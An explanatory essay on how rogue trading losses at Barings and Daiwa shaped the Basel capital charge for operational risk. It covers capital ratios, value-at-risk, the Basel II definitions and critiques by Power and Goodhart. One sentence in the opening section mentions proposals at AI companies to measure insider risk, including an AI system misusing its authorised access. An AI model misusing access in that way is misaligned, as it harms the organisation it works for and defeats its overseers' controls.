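# Rogue trading losses and the capital charge for operational risk, from Barings to Basel II and after

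## What bank capital is for, and where fraud by staff fitted in before 1995

Bank supervisors define operational risk as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud by employees, payments sent to the wrong account, computer breakdowns and fires. Since the late 2000s, supervisors in many countries have required banks to hold a set amount of capital, broadly their shareholders' money, against this risk. This amount is called the operational risk capital charge. Work on the charge sped up after two scandals in 1995, when Barings, a British merchant bank, and Daiwa, a Japanese bank, discovered that traders had run up huge losses on positions the banks knew nothing about.

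Banks at first calculated the charge either as a share of their income or with their own statistical models, and a fixed formula has since replaced the models. It is far from obvious whether a capital figure does anything to prevent a rare loss that someone is deliberately hiding. Since 2024 the same question has come up at companies that develop AI, where some researchers have proposed measuring insider risk, the risk that a person or AI system with authorised access causes harm by misusing it.

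### Capital and the 8% minimum

A bank funds its loans and securities mostly with deposits and borrowing, which it must repay. The rest is capital, chiefly what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. Losses on loans and trades come out of capital first, and depositors lose money only once it has run out. Capital is money that nobody can demand back from the bank. The bank can lend it out like any other funds and need not keep it as cash. Regulatory capital is the amount of shareholders' money and similar funds that supervisors require a bank to hold to absorb losses.

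Until the 1980s supervisors mostly judged each bank's capital case by case. The United States had tried a fixed rule in 1864, with minimum capital that rose with the population of the town where a bank did business. Yet *Basel III A* (McNamara, Piontek and Metrick, 2014) reports that in 1972 an official of the agency that supervises American national banks dismissed capital ratios as "arbitrary formulas". Two failures in 1974 began to change this. Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank with large foreign exchange losses, closed in the middle of a trading day and left the banks it dealt with short of about $600 million. Less than four months later Franklin National Bank of New York became the largest American bank failure up to that time. It too had lost money on foreign exchange, and regulators spoke of mismanagement and possible fraud.

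The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of industrial countries, responded by founding what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its members are central banks and supervisory authorities, now 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, and it is based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Its standards do not bind banks directly. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force, and it relies on its members to write the standards into domestic rules (Basel Committee, 2018). American agencies, for example, finished their own rules for the Committee's first capital standard in 1989, a year after the standard appeared, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, an archived summary.

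That first standard was the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called the 1988 Accord or Basel I. The Committee wanted to stop the decline in big banks' capital and to stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting the rest. Under the Accord, a bank's capital had to be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of a bank's exposures, each multiplied by a weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100% according to its risk. Cash and the debt of industrial countries' governments generally had a weight of 0%, short-term claims on other banks 20%, home mortgages 50% and ordinary company loans 100%. At least half of the required capital had to be core capital, meaning shares and published reserves. The rest could be supplementary items such as certain long-dated debts.

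Power (2003), in *The Invention of Operational Risk*, argues that the only rationale for the 8% requirement was that it roughly matched the capital banks outside Japan already held. Nobody derived it from an estimate of what banks might lose.

Suppose a bank has 60 of cash and government bonds, 80 of home mortgages and 60 of company loans. Its total assets are 200, but its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 40 + 60 = 100. It has capital of 10, all of it core, so its ratio is 10%. The bank then finds that a trader has been concealing a losing position, and closing the position costs 3. The bank pays in cash, which carries a zero weight, so risk-weighted assets stay at 100. Capital falls to 7 and the ratio to 7%, below the 8% minimum. No depositor has lost anything, but the bank must now raise 1 of new capital or shrink its risk-weighted assets to 87.5.

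The bank's ratio would have fallen further, to 4%, if half its capital had been core and half supplementary. The loss would have cut core capital from 5 to 2, and supplementary capital may not count for more than core capital, so only 2 of it would have counted.

### Absorbing a loss and preventing one

A capital charge is the amount of regulatory capital required for one kind of risk. It can absorb a loss, as in the example, and it can also give managers a reason to prevent one, if a safer bank needs less capital. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) includes both aims, a "capital cushion" for trading losses and the discipline that capital requirements impose. Most of the later argument about operational risk concerns the difference between these aims, because a charge can absorb losses without giving managers a reason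 to prevent them.

The size of the capital charge determines how much loss it can absorb, but the charge encourages prevention only if it falls when managers reduce the risk. Suppose the bank above must hold 2 against fraud by its staff, and each unit of capital costs it 0.1 a year more than a unit of deposits. If the charge drops from 2 to 1 once the bank separates its traders from the clerks who confirm and pay for the trades, the bank saves 0.1 a year, which justifies the separation if it costs less than that. If the charge is a fixed share of the bank's income, the separation saves nothing in capital, though the bank would still have the 2 to absorb a loss.

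The owners already stand to lose the 3, so the charge, at 0.1 a year, adds little to the motive they already have. A bank also calculates its ratio from its own books, which by definition omit a concealed loss. The bank in the example therefore reports a healthy 10% until the loss is discovered, so its ratio gives no warning.

### Credit risk, market risk and what was left over

The Committee's central concern in 1988 was credit risk, the risk that a borrower or trading partner fails to pay. It acknowledged other risks, naming investment, interest rate, exchange rate and concentration risk, but left their treatment to national supervisors for the time being. It did not list fraud or error among them.

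Market risk, the risk of loss when prices move against a bank's holdings, was the first risk after credit risk to get its own capital charge. The Committee proposed a standard method in April 1993, and banks asked to use the models they already used to measure trading risk. In January 1996 the Committee agreed to let a bank's own model set its regulatory capital for the first time, with effect by the end of 1997. Banks had complained for some time that the 1988 weights were arbitrary and penalised those who managed risk well. Power sees the 1996 decision as a shift from command towards supervised self-regulation.

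The models calculate value-at-risk, the loss that a bank should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred, judging by at least a year of past price movements. The charge is the previous day's value-at-risk or three times the average of the last sixty business days, whichever is higher. To include the charge in the 1988 ratio, the bank multiplies it by 12.5 (1 divided by 8%) and adds the result to its risk-weighted assets. If the bank in the example has an average value-at-risk of 0.2 and the previous day's figure is similar, the charge is 0.6. That adds 7.5 to its risk-weighted assets and lowers the ratio from 10% to about 9.3%.

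Some banks objected to the tripling, saying their models were precise. The Committee answered that extreme price moves happen more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that the past can mislead, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. It did have one strong check on the models, called backtesting. A bank produces a risk figure every trading day and can compare it with the actual change in the portfolio's value, which gives about 250 comparisons a year. A bank whose model does badly gets a multiplier above three.

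Years can pass between large frauds, so they don't provide the frequent data that a value-at-risk model uses. Such a model also covers only the positions that someone has entered into the bank's systems.

The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2001) says that the capital held for credit risk "implicitly covers other risks", which would include fraud and error by staff. Power remarks that this reading of the 1988 Accord was perhaps possible only in hindsight, and the text of the Accord gives him some support. The capital could absorb a loss from fraud as readily as one from a bad loan, but the requirement took no account of a bank's controls. Two banks with the same loans needed the same minimum capital even if one of them let its traders settle their own trades, so the requirement gave banks no reason to prevent such losses.

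Supervisors dealt with prevention separately, through their oversight of internal controls. British banking law, for example, had covered control systems since 1987. The Basel Committee's *Risk management guidelines for derivatives* (1994), issued seven months before Barings fell, has a chapter on internal controls and audits and a short part on "operations risk", alongside credit, market, liquidity and legal risk. All this was guidance to managers and set no capital figure. In the text reproduced by the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, the Committee stressed that capital requirements "are not by themselves sufficient" and called sound internal risk management essential. After consulting the industry, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority adopted the paper in full that December as its own *Risk management guidelines for derivatives* (1994).

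The two strands overlapped in one practice. Power notes that supervisors traditionally set a bank's capital requirement above the minimum when they thought poorly of its controls. This was an incentive of the second kind, though it rested on a supervisor's judgement, not a formula.

The leftover risk was real. Herring, in *BCCI & Barings*, treats the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which regulators shut in 1991, as an international bank that failed because of fraud.

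### Rogue trading

Rogue trading is trading beyond authority by an employee who hides the positions or the losses from the employer. A trader who buys bonds within the bank's limits and loses money when prices fall has caused an ordinary market loss. The bank chose to run that risk, its models included the position, and a risk manager could have ordered a sale on any day. If a trader exceeds a limit and that evening's reports show it, the trader has broken the rules, but the bank can still act. A rogue trader may hold the same bonds and lose the same amount, but nobody else at the bank has chosen the risk or can stop it. The rogue trader does not need to steal anything, since the lost money goes to whoever took the other side of the trades.

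Nick Leeson of Barings is the standard case. He had authority to trade between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges, which his managers considered low-risk because it involved no outright bet on prices. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he also took outright positions without authority for two and a half years.

Operational risk also differs from credit and market risk because it has only a downside, according to Shevchenko and Peters (2013) in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*. A bank accepts credit and market risk because it hopes to earn something from them, but it cannot choose to accept more rogue trading in return for more profit.

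### Frequency, severity and the tail

Estimating such losses requires knowing their frequency (how often they occur in a year) and their severity (how large each one is). Together, these determine how the yearly total varies. The tail of a loss distribution is the part that contains the rare, very large losses.

Card fraud causes frequent small losses, while rogue trading causes rare large ones. Suppose the bank in the example suffers 1,000 card frauds a year at 0.0005 each, a total of 0.5 that is about the same every year. Suppose it also loses 3 on a concealed position once in fifty years. The expected loss is the average annual loss over many years, which is 0.5 for the cards plus a fiftieth of 3, or 0.06, for the concealed position, making 0.56. The unexpected loss is the amount by which a bad year's loss exceeds that average. In the year when the concealed position is discovered, the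 bank loses 3.5, so the unexpected loss is 2.94.

The Committee wrote in 2001 that, in principle, a bank should cover expected losses with provisions (money set aside in advance) and keep capital for unexpected ones. But accounting rules in many countries allowed provisions only for events that had already happened, and banks seemed to deduct card fraud from their income as it occurred.

The capital needed to cover the tail depends heavily on how cautious the supervisor is. To survive 95 years out of 100, the bank needs only 0.5, because the concealed position occurs in just 2 years out of 100 and so doesn't affect the calculation. To survive 99 years out of 100, it needs 3.5. The whole difference comes from the concealed position, and the bank can hardly learn from experience how often such losses occur. If the true rate is once in fifty years, there is about an 80% chance that ten years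 of records will show none.

### The three pillars of Basel II

The Committee proposed Basel II, the replacement for the 1988 Accord, in June 1999 and published it in June 2004. It has three pillars. Pillar 1 is the minimum capital requirement, which now includes an explicit charge for operational risk as well as those for credit and market risk. Pillar 2 is supervisory review, in which supervisors judge a bank's controls and its own assessment of the capital it needs, and can demand more. Pillar 3 is public disclosure, so that investors and lenders can judge how a bank runs its business. The Committee's 2001 paper gave operational risk a place under all three pillars and assigned the judgement of a bank's control environment to Pillar 2. McNamara and his co-authors regard Basel II as a synthesis of the old discretionary approach and the fixed ratio, though it is much longer than Basel I,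 at almost 350 pages compared with 30.

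## Barings and Daiwa, 1995: what failed and what supervisors concluded

In February 1995, Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed within days of discovering one trader's hidden losses, which came to about $1.5 billion. Banks did not then have to hold capital specifically against fraud by their own staff. That September Daiwa, a large Japanese bank based in Osaka, told American regulators that a trader at its New York branch had lost $1.1 billion over twelve years. In both banks the trader also controlled the records that should have exposed him. Daiwa lost its American business but continued to operate elsewhere.

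### Barings

The main official account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Board advised the Bank of England, which then supervised British banks, and published the report in July, less than five months after the collapse. According to Hansard (1995), the British parliamentary record, Leeson declined to cooperate and legal obstacles kept some Singapore documents from the Board. Singapore's finance minister appointed his own inspectors, who reported in September.

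Leeson became general manager and head trader of Baring Futures Singapore, a remote subsidiary, in 1992. Banks normally separate the front office, which makes trades, from the back office, which confirms them with the other party, pays for them and records them, so a trader who wants to hide a loss needs help from someone in the other office. Leeson ran both offices. He put losing trades into error account 88888, which Barings had opened for small trading mistakes, and falsified entries and reports so that the account seemed to balance.

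Leeson could falsify the books, but he still had to pay the exchange. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later purchase or sale, and the exchange makes margin calls, or demands for cash, on anyone whose position is losing money. Leeson met most of his margin calls with money from London, and the Board found that London sent it without independently checking his requests or trying to match them to known trades. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that managers who examined the supporting information from Singapore should have discovered that it was meaningless. The managers seem to have believed that they were lending to clients. If so, they thought Barings had lent clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, yet its credit committee never reviewed the loans. Just before the collapse, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia,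 the funding for Singapore was twice the whole group's capital.

Managers also did not ask where the profits came from. Leeson's supposedly low-risk trading between Singapore and Osaka at one point supplied over 60% of the revenue of Barings' derivatives operations worldwide. The group's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million after setting aside the same amount for bonuses. The hidden losses for that year were £185 million, so the group had lost £83 million. Without bonuses, it would have earned only £19 million.

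Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore in July and August 1994 and warned that Leeson could make a trade and then have his own staff settle and record it as he wished. They recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings did not do so. An early draft of the audit also proposed comparing the exchange's margin calls with the money that other Barings companies sent to Singapore, which would have directly tested his requests for funds. Leeson objected that this was unnecessary and cumbersome, a senior manager took his side, and the proposal was left out of the final version. Leeson reported to several managers, none of whom accepted responsibility for his activities at any time in 1994.

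The Board also criticised the Bank of England but did not hold it responsible for the collapse. Banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure worth more than 25% of their capital. In 1993 the Bank gave Barings an "informal concession" on this rule, and it took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The Board called the concession an error of judgement but could not determine whether the delay contributed to the collapse. The Bank had also agreed to supervise Barings' securities company and its bank as if they were one firm, which in practice weakened control over the money going to Singapore.

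The journal article *'The Old Lady and the Alchemist' or 'The Collapse of Barings'* accuses the Board, chaired by the Governor of the Bank, of refusing to criticise the Bank and passing the blame to Leeson and a single Bank official. The accusation goes too far, given the findings on the concession. Clarke also told Parliament that the Board's independent members had reviewed the regulators' part separately, with a team from outside the Bank.

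### Daiwa

Toshihide Iguchi traded US government bonds at Daiwa's New York branch and also ran its custody department, which kept securities and the records of who owned them. He covered his trading losses by selling securities out of custody and falsifying the records to show they were still there.

The Federal Reserve told Daiwa that Iguchi should no longer both trade securities and account for the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Some Clues Missed,' Greenspan Says of Daiwa* (1995). The branch's managers replied in writing that they had separated custody from trading, but they left the arrangement unchanged, according to *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (1995), a statement to the US Senate by Helfer, head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In 1992 the managers had also moved traders out of one office before an examination and disguised the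 trading room as a storage area. They admitted this a year later, but the Federal Reserve did not respond with a deeper examination. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, conceded in 1995 that "some clues were missed".

Iguchi confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president dated 17 July 1995. The bank informally told the Japanese Ministry of Finance on 8 August and told the Federal Reserve only on 18 September. In between, it filed a report with American regulators that omitted the loss, and the branch's general manager helped Iguchi sell more securities to cover interest on the missing ones. American law required the bank to report such losses. Daiwa later said that the ministry's worries about the Japanese economy had reinforced its decision to wait.

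In October, after investigations had begun, Daiwa disclosed another hidden loss. Its American subsidiary, Daiwa Bank Trust Company, had lost about $97 million on bonds between 1984 and 1987, and senior managers had moved the loss to a company in the Cayman Islands. Federal and state examiners had visited the subsidiary ten times between 1984 and 1994 and criticised its policies and controls every time. On several visits they complained that it did not make staff take two consecutive weeks of holiday. Supervisors favour that rule because a person hiding something usually has to be at work every day to keep altering the records.

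At the start of November, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and six states ordered Daiwa to end its banking business in the United States by 2 February 1996. The bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges that February and paid a fine of $340 million. Iguchi went to prison for four years. Capital played no part in the decision to close the subsidiary. Helfer described it as "well capitalized" in her testimony explaining why the FDIC was withdrawing its insurance. She cited the concealment, the poor controls and the impossibility of relying on its managers' promises.

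### Why Barings died and Daiwa survived

The table compares the two banks' losses with their capital. Barings recorded capital of about £350 million at the end of 1994, which did not account for the hidden losses. The figure for Daiwa uses an often-quoted estimate that the loss was about a seventh of its capital, which would put that capital at nearly $8 billion.

| | Hidden loss | Loss as a multiple of capital |
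|---|---|---|
| Barings, end of 1994 | over £200 million | about 0.6 |
| Barings, 27 February 1995 | £827 million | about 2.4 |
| Barings, after closing all positions | £927 million | about 2.6 |
| Daiwa, September 1995 | $1.1 billion | about 0.14 |

Daiwa could absorb its loss because it was a much bigger bank than Barings. On that estimate, the loss and the fine together came to less than a fifth of its capital.

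Barings also had little time to find its loss. The hidden loss roughly quadrupled in two months as share prices in Tokyo fell and Leeson kept adding to his positions, and a quarter of the eventual loss came on a single day. Daiwa's loss grew by an average of about $90 million a year. The Reserve Bank of Australia judged that Barings might have survived if it had found the loss at the end of December. Barings had £350 million of capital and would have needed at least £577 million more to survive the final loss. A few clerks could have saved the bank in December by comparing the margin payments with the trades.

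Goodhart (2001) points out in *Operational Risk* that the losses at Barings fell on shareholders, managers and bondholders, and that depositors lost nothing. The Dutch group ING took over the business without public money.

Sumitomo Corporation lost more than either bank. In June 1996 it announced that its chief copper trader, Yasuo Hamanaka, had hidden losses of $1.8 billion over about ten years, and it later raised the figure to $2.6 billion. Because Sumitomo was a Japanese trading company, bank capital rules did not apply to it, and it paid for the loss out of its own resources.

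### What managers and regulators could have known

Executives at both banks presented the losses as the secret work of one man. A 1998 study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research tested that claim against Leeson's memoir, press reports and the documents of the official investigations. It accepted that the size of the losses surprised top executives and regulators, but accused them of "culpable ignorance" because they had failed to see the problem for years.

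Much of the evidence is hard to explain away. Account 88888 appeared in a file that Barings' Singapore office sent to London every day. In September 1993 the Singapore exchange wrote to Leeson's superiors about breaches of its rules and enclosed a trade ticket from the account. Iguchi's scheme at Daiwa required at least 30,000 false documents. The study is equally critical of the American regulators. They took no disciplinary action against their own officials and said their mistakes were visible only in hindsight, although they had known since 1993 that Daiwa's managers had lied to them.

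The inquiries into Barings disagreed about whether ignorance explains management's failure. Leeson had invented a large payment owed to the bank at the end of 1994 to fill a gap in the accounts, and the outside auditors asked about it. The Singapore inspectors concluded that two senior managers, Peter Norris and James Bax, actively played the matter down and discouraged an independent investigation. The Board of Banking Supervision found no evidence of a cover-up, only a response that was too slow and too weak. The Bank of England's *Annual Report under the Banking Act for 1995/96* (1996) describes the disagreement and notes that the Board had no access to local managers and documents in Singapore. The inspectors' finding therefore probably deserves more weight on this point.

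The study proposes opportunity-cost reporting, in which a bank measures each trader by the current market value of the positions and by what the money behind them could have earned elsewhere. Accounting rules let banks treat some losses as "paper" losses that they need not disclose, and the study argues that this habit also hides the losses from managers. Opportunity-cost reporting would have deducted the cost of all the cash Leeson was drawing from London from his supposed profits, and someone might have asked why trades without risk needed so much of it.

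An up-to-date valuation would have helped less at Daiwa. The custody records still listed the missing bonds, so the valuation would have priced bonds that were gone. Someone independent of Iguchi had to check whether the bank still held them. At Barings, too, the valuation would have been only as good as the list of positions, which Leeson controlled.

### What supervisors asked for

Supervisors responded by calling for better controls and faster exchange of information between countries. They did not yet ask banks to hold capital against fraud or error. How far the scandals led to the later capital charge is a separate question.

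The Board's lessons for bank managers were elementary. Managers should understand the businesses they run and make clear who is responsible for each. They should separate trading from settlement, put independent risk managers over every activity, and quickly correct any serious weakness that auditors report. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded from the speed of the collapse that statistical returns would generally not give early warning of trading losses, and that supervisors should look instead at how banks measure and control their risks.

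The Board also made 17 recommendations to the Bank of England, which accepted them all and had discussed 15 in detail with the Board by the end of 1995. Supervisors extended a programme of meetings with banks' internal auditors, whose counterparts at Barings had given a warning that the bank ignored. They also asked to meet the chairmen of audit committees, though some banks insisted that executives attend as well. Any concession on large exposures now needed formal approval from a head of division and an annual review.

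The Bank made its largest changes to the supervision of whole groups. It would treat an operation as significant if it used more than 5% of the group's regulatory capital, produced more than 5% of its revenue or profit, or involved an exposure above 10% of the bank's capital. Baring Futures Singapore, with funding worth twice the group's capital, would have far exceeded the last threshold.

In the United States, the FDIC told its examiners to follow trades from start to settlement and to check that a bank's auditors had confirmed the securities the bank held at other institutions. It considered having examiners confirm a sample of trades with outsiders, but hesitated over the cost. Helfer warned that examiners rely on a bank's books and on what its officials tell them, so they may miss a fraud that managers are helping to hide.

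Both cases also crossed borders. Baring Futures Singapore answered to an exchange in one country while the group's main supervisor was in another, and the Japanese Ministry of Finance knew of Daiwa's loss almost six weeks before the Americans did. A senior ministry official later conceded that the delay might not fit the spirit of the Basel Concordat, the Basel Committee's agreement on how a bank's home supervisor and the supervisors of its foreign offices share their work.

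The Bank of England met foreign supervisors more often and negotiated written agreements with several of them. It found the practical questions awkward. For example, it was unclear whether a foreign futures exchange worried about a British bank's subsidiary should call its own country's regulator, the British securities regulator or the Bank. It was also unclear how much information the exchange should pass on without overwhelming the recipient. The Basel Committee and the international body of securities regulators were due to report on these questions before the summit of the leading industrial countries in June 1996.

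In one area, supervisors did use capital requirements to encourage better controls. A British bank needed less capital for its trading if the Bank of England approved its risk model, and the Bank's specialists inspected trading controls as well as the mathematics before agreeing. They made more than 30 such visits in 1995/96. Almost every bank they reviewed got some form of approval, but many got it only on condition that they improved their trading operations by a set date.

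## How operational risk got its own capital charge, 1997 to 2004

By 1996 a British bank could lower its capital requirement for trading if the Bank of England approved its risk model, but the Basel standards still had no capital charge for fraud, error or computer failure. The Basel Committee adopted one in June 2004, after consulting on it for five years and halving the rate it first proposed.

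### Two surveys and a proposal

The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, and the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand surveyed banks on operational risk in March 1997. According to Power, they explored several definitions of the term. Many banks used it for all risks other than credit and market risk, so the survey at least raised the question of what those other risks were.

Banks still had no agreed definition of operational risk in 1998. For the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Management*, published that year, a working group of supervisors interviewed about thirty large banks. Some defined operational risk as human or technical error, and others included legal risk or interruptions to business. About half had given someone formal responsibility for measuring and monitoring it, but only a few had a formal system for doing so. The factors the banks tracked, such as audit ratings,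 error rates and transaction volume, had no proven link to the size or frequency of losses. Only a handful of the banks admitted to a large loss.

At least two of the banks interviewed penalised managers more heavily for problems that auditors or supervisors found than for problems the managers had reported themselves. Several others hoped to charge each business for the capital its operational risk tied up. Most of the banks thought it was too early for supervisors to prescribe a measurement method or a numerical limit, and wanted them to press for better management instead. The Basel Committee's chairman, William McDonough, promised only to keep monitoring developments, according to the Committee's *The Basle Committee releases paper on operational risk management* (1998).

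In June 1999, nine months after that survey, the Basel Committee proposed an explicit capital charge for risks other than credit and market risk, principally operational risk. Its *Consultative paper on a new capital adequacy framework* describes these other risks as "too important not to be treated separately". The Committee was still looking for a practical way to calculate the charge.

The change probably came about because the Basel Committee was rewriting the credit risk rules at the same time, not because banks had learned to measure operational risk in those nine months. The capital required under the crude 1988 weights had implicitly covered other risks too. In January 2001 the Committee explained that less of this cushion would remain if the new credit risk rules followed actual risk more closely.

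The European Commission planned a similar charge for a different reason. GlobalCapital's *The EU on Capital Adequacy* reports that the Commission expected an explicit requirement to "raise managerial awareness" and encourage better internal systems. The Commission's aim was to help prevent losses, whereas the Committee's argument about the cushion concerned only absorbing them. In the United States, Hawke, who headed the OCC, the national bank supervisor, thought the main difficulty would be finding a charge that suited banks with different business strategies.

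### Agreeing on a definition

The 1999 proposal did not define operational risk, and bankers tried to do so before the supervisors could. Shirreff, in *Risk management*, reported their fear that the Committee would rush into a formula based on turnover or assets, when they thought the risk depended on the quality of management, organisation and systems. Three trade associations, including the British one, commissioned a new survey from PricewaterhouseCoopers, the successor to Coopers & Lybrand. It covered 40 of the world's 100 largest banks, according to *Survey Finds More Banks Aware Of Operational Risk*. Jane, in *The Five Stages of Operational Risk Management*, an extract from the results, pointed out that a bank runs operational risk before it makes its first loan, and that only the idea of managing it as a separate discipline was new.

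In its January 2001 paper, the Basel Committee adopted the industry's definition of operational risk almost word for word. It defined operational risk as the risk of direct or indirect loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition included legal risk but excluded strategic and reputational risk.

The Committee defined operational risk by its causes, which affects how rogue trading losses are classified. An authorised bet on Japanese shares that goes wrong is a market loss, but if a trader makes the same bet without authority and hides it, the loss is operational because it came from a person and a failed process, even though share prices fell in both cases.

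Power sees a question of blame behind the definition. A bank can reasonably hold its head of information security responsible for a system failure, but not for bad marketing or a change in tax law. A wide definition therefore covers the work of senior managers. On one reading, a bank that fails to test its market risk model against extreme prices has an operational problem, which would mean operational risk managers oversee the other risk departments.

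The words "direct or indirect" caused trouble at once. The Committee intended to count payments to third parties, write-downs and the cost of fixing a problem, but not spending on better controls. It could not yet say whether to count near misses, and it asked for comments. By September the words had gone. *Basel Committee Proposals for Operational Risk* (Cole, 2001), a presentation by the Federal Reserve official who had co-chaired the working group behind the 1998 survey, defines operational risk simply as the risk of loss from the same list of causes. The Committee has kept this definition ever since, including in *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk*, the later standard that replaced the Basel II methods. Under a note in that standard, legal risk includes fines and private settlements.

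### From 20% of minimum capital to 12%

The January 2001 paper also gave the first figures. Some banks already estimated their economic capital, the amount they believed they needed to survive their own risks, regardless of regulatory requirements. In a small sample of these banks, operational risk accounted for 20% of economic capital on average. The Basel Committee lacked adequate loss data, so it set the new charge to produce 20% of the minimum regulatory capital that banks then held. It provisionally estimated that this would require a charge of about 30% of a bank's gross income, which is roughly net interest plus net fees and trading profits.

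The Committee offered banks three methods and hoped they would move from the simplest to the most demanding. The Basic Indicator Approach applied one percentage to the whole bank. The Standardised Approach applied a different percentage to each business line. Under the Internal Measurement Approach, a bank would estimate its average loss for each type of event in each business line, and supervisors would multiply that estimate by a factor, called gamma, to allow for bad years. The Committee intended a typical bank to need less capital at each step, as a reward for better measurement, and a bank that had moved on could not return to a simpler method.

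The Committee admitted that a bank's own record might not include a rare, severe loss, so it promised to set the multiplier, gamma, cautiously. Multiplying a bank's average loss was still an awkward basis for a charge against rogue trading. A bank with no frauds on record would have an estimated average fraud loss of zero, and so no charge for fraud at any gamma, unless it added loss data from other sources.

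Banks attacked the 20% figure. First Union, an American bank, suggested in a comment letter that many banks, when reporting their economic capital, had lumped the risk of fraud, error and accidents together with the risk that a business model would fail or that conditions would change. American Banker's *Making Basel Better* quotes the letter as saying that the two together came to about 20%. The Committee had explicitly excluded strategic risk, so on this argument the charge included capital for something outside its own definition. The objection is a good one, because the banks in the sample had drawn up their figures before the definition existed, and Goodhart noted that each probably defined the risk in its own way.

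In September 2001 the Committee reduced the target to 12%. PLANSPONSOR's *Basel Committee Backs Off Capital Standard Proposal* (2001) attributes the cut to the industry's protests and adds that the Committee mentioned the insurance that banks already bought against operational losses. The change appeared with the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk* (2001), a working paper that gave banks about a month to reply.

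Cole's timetable at that point was a final accord in the second half of 2002 and use by banks from 2005. Instead, the Committee published another full proposal in 2003, after a trial in which banks calculated what the new rules would require of them, and the final text in June 2004. By then it had withdrawn gamma and replaced the Internal Measurement Approach with the Advanced Measurement Approaches, which let banks use their own models. In the final text, the Committee described the process since 1999 as an extensive consultation in all its member countries.

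### Did Barings create the category?

Power argues that regulators were already discussing operational risk when they "marshalled" Barings and Daiwa to construct a history for that discussion. He thinks people could describe the two cases as failures of operational risk only after the category existed. Accounts of operational risk often start with Barings, and Power admits that it is tempting to see Leeson as the "unwitting inventor" of the category. He compares Leeson with Robert Maxwell, the British publisher whose misuse of company pension money became the standard example in debates on corporate governance.

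Power gives three pieces of evidence. An American accounting body, COSO, used the term "operations risk" in a 1991 document on internal control. The Basel Committee was already reconsidering the scope of its 1988 rules when Barings failed. Power looked at the annual reports of ten large banks in Australia, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and only two had mentioned operational risk before 1998.

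The annual reports are evidence against the simplest version of the Barings story, in which the collapse created the category of operational risk. If it had, banks might have begun to write about operational risk in their reports for 1995 or 1996, when investors were most worried about rogue traders. Most waited until around the time the Committee published its survey. However, Power calls the sample non-systematic, and a bank may well discuss a risk internally for years before mentioning it to shareholders. The evidence on the Committee is also weaker than it looks, because the Committee's work before 1995 on extending the 1988 rules mostly concerned market risk.

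The Committee's papers partly support Power. Its derivatives guidelines used the term "operations risk" seven months before Barings fell. The 1998 survey report does not name Barings or Daiwa, and the Committee's officials said at the time that many banks were preoccupied with the Year 2000 problem, the fear that computers would misread the new date. When the Committee explained in 2001 why other risks were growing, it listed outsourcing, securitisation (the packaging of loans for sale to investors), specialised processing, new technology and complex products, but did not list fraud.

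After bankers objected to the charge, supervisors drew up a list of more than 100 operational losses above $100 million each. Hull's textbook *Risk Management and Financial Institutions* gives examples from it, including Barings, Daiwa, a $303 million loss at Salomon Brothers from a change of computer systems, and a $250 million settlement over sex discrimination at Merrill Lynch. The supervisors were using old cases to defend a proposal they had already made, which is close to what Power means by marshalling.

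Barings and Daiwa probably made an existing idea urgent and gave it a memorable example. Every step towards a capital charge came after 1995, and the first of the surveys came from the trade body in Britain, Barings' home country. The 1998 report lists failures of internal control and governance first among operational risks, and its examples include dealers who exceed their authority. The ECB's *A Reflection on Recent Developments in the Operational Risk Management Frameworks* (2011) treats Barings as the classic case, yet it begins its account of the regulation with the 1998 report. The Committee's stated reasons for a capital charge, as opposed to better controls, relate mostly to the revision of the credit risk rules.

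### Goodhart's objection: a disguised add-on

The most searching criticism of the charge also rests on that revision. Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, began by asking why regulators should set capital for operational risk at all. Regulation may serve to protect customers, but extra capital does not stop a bank from misleading them about prices. Regulation may also prevent a failure at one bank from starting runs on others, but he argued that fraud rarely has that effect because it is peculiar to the bank where it happens. When Barings fell, nobody could tell which other bank had a trader like Leeson, so depositors had no reason to run from any particular one. Shareholders and managers, who bore the loss, could decide for themselves how much capital to hold against such losses.

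He did allow an exception for very large banks, whose failure can disturb markets far away. Barings itself caused trouble on the futures exchange in Osaka. His argument is also weak for any bank that a government would feel obliged to rescue, because taxpayers would then share the loss with the owners.

Goodhart thought operational risk was partly a "smoke-screen" for an add-on to offset a fall in capital elsewhere in Basel II. Banks with better methods of measuring credit risk were to receive lower requirements, to encourage them to adopt those methods, and the authorities did not want average capital across the system to fall as a result.

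Suppose the new credit risk rules cut the requirement for the bank in the earlier example from 8 to 7.04, and the charge for operational risk adds 12% of the old minimum, or 0.96. The total is 8 again. According to Power, the Committee's 2002 trial was meant to check that total capital across the banking system stayed broadly the same and that individual banks would still gain from the advanced methods. He found these two objectives apparently contradictory.

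The Committee had already conceded part of the point when it wrote that more accurate credit risk rules would leave less of a buffer for other risks. It argued that those risks were real and substantial, so the buffer needed replacing. Both accounts can be true. But a plain add-on would have raised every bank's requirement in the same proportion, whereas a charge on income falls hardest on banks that earn fees and make few loans, since they had needed little capital under the 1988 rules. Goodhart worried that the charge would drive asset management out of banks and into firms not subject to it.

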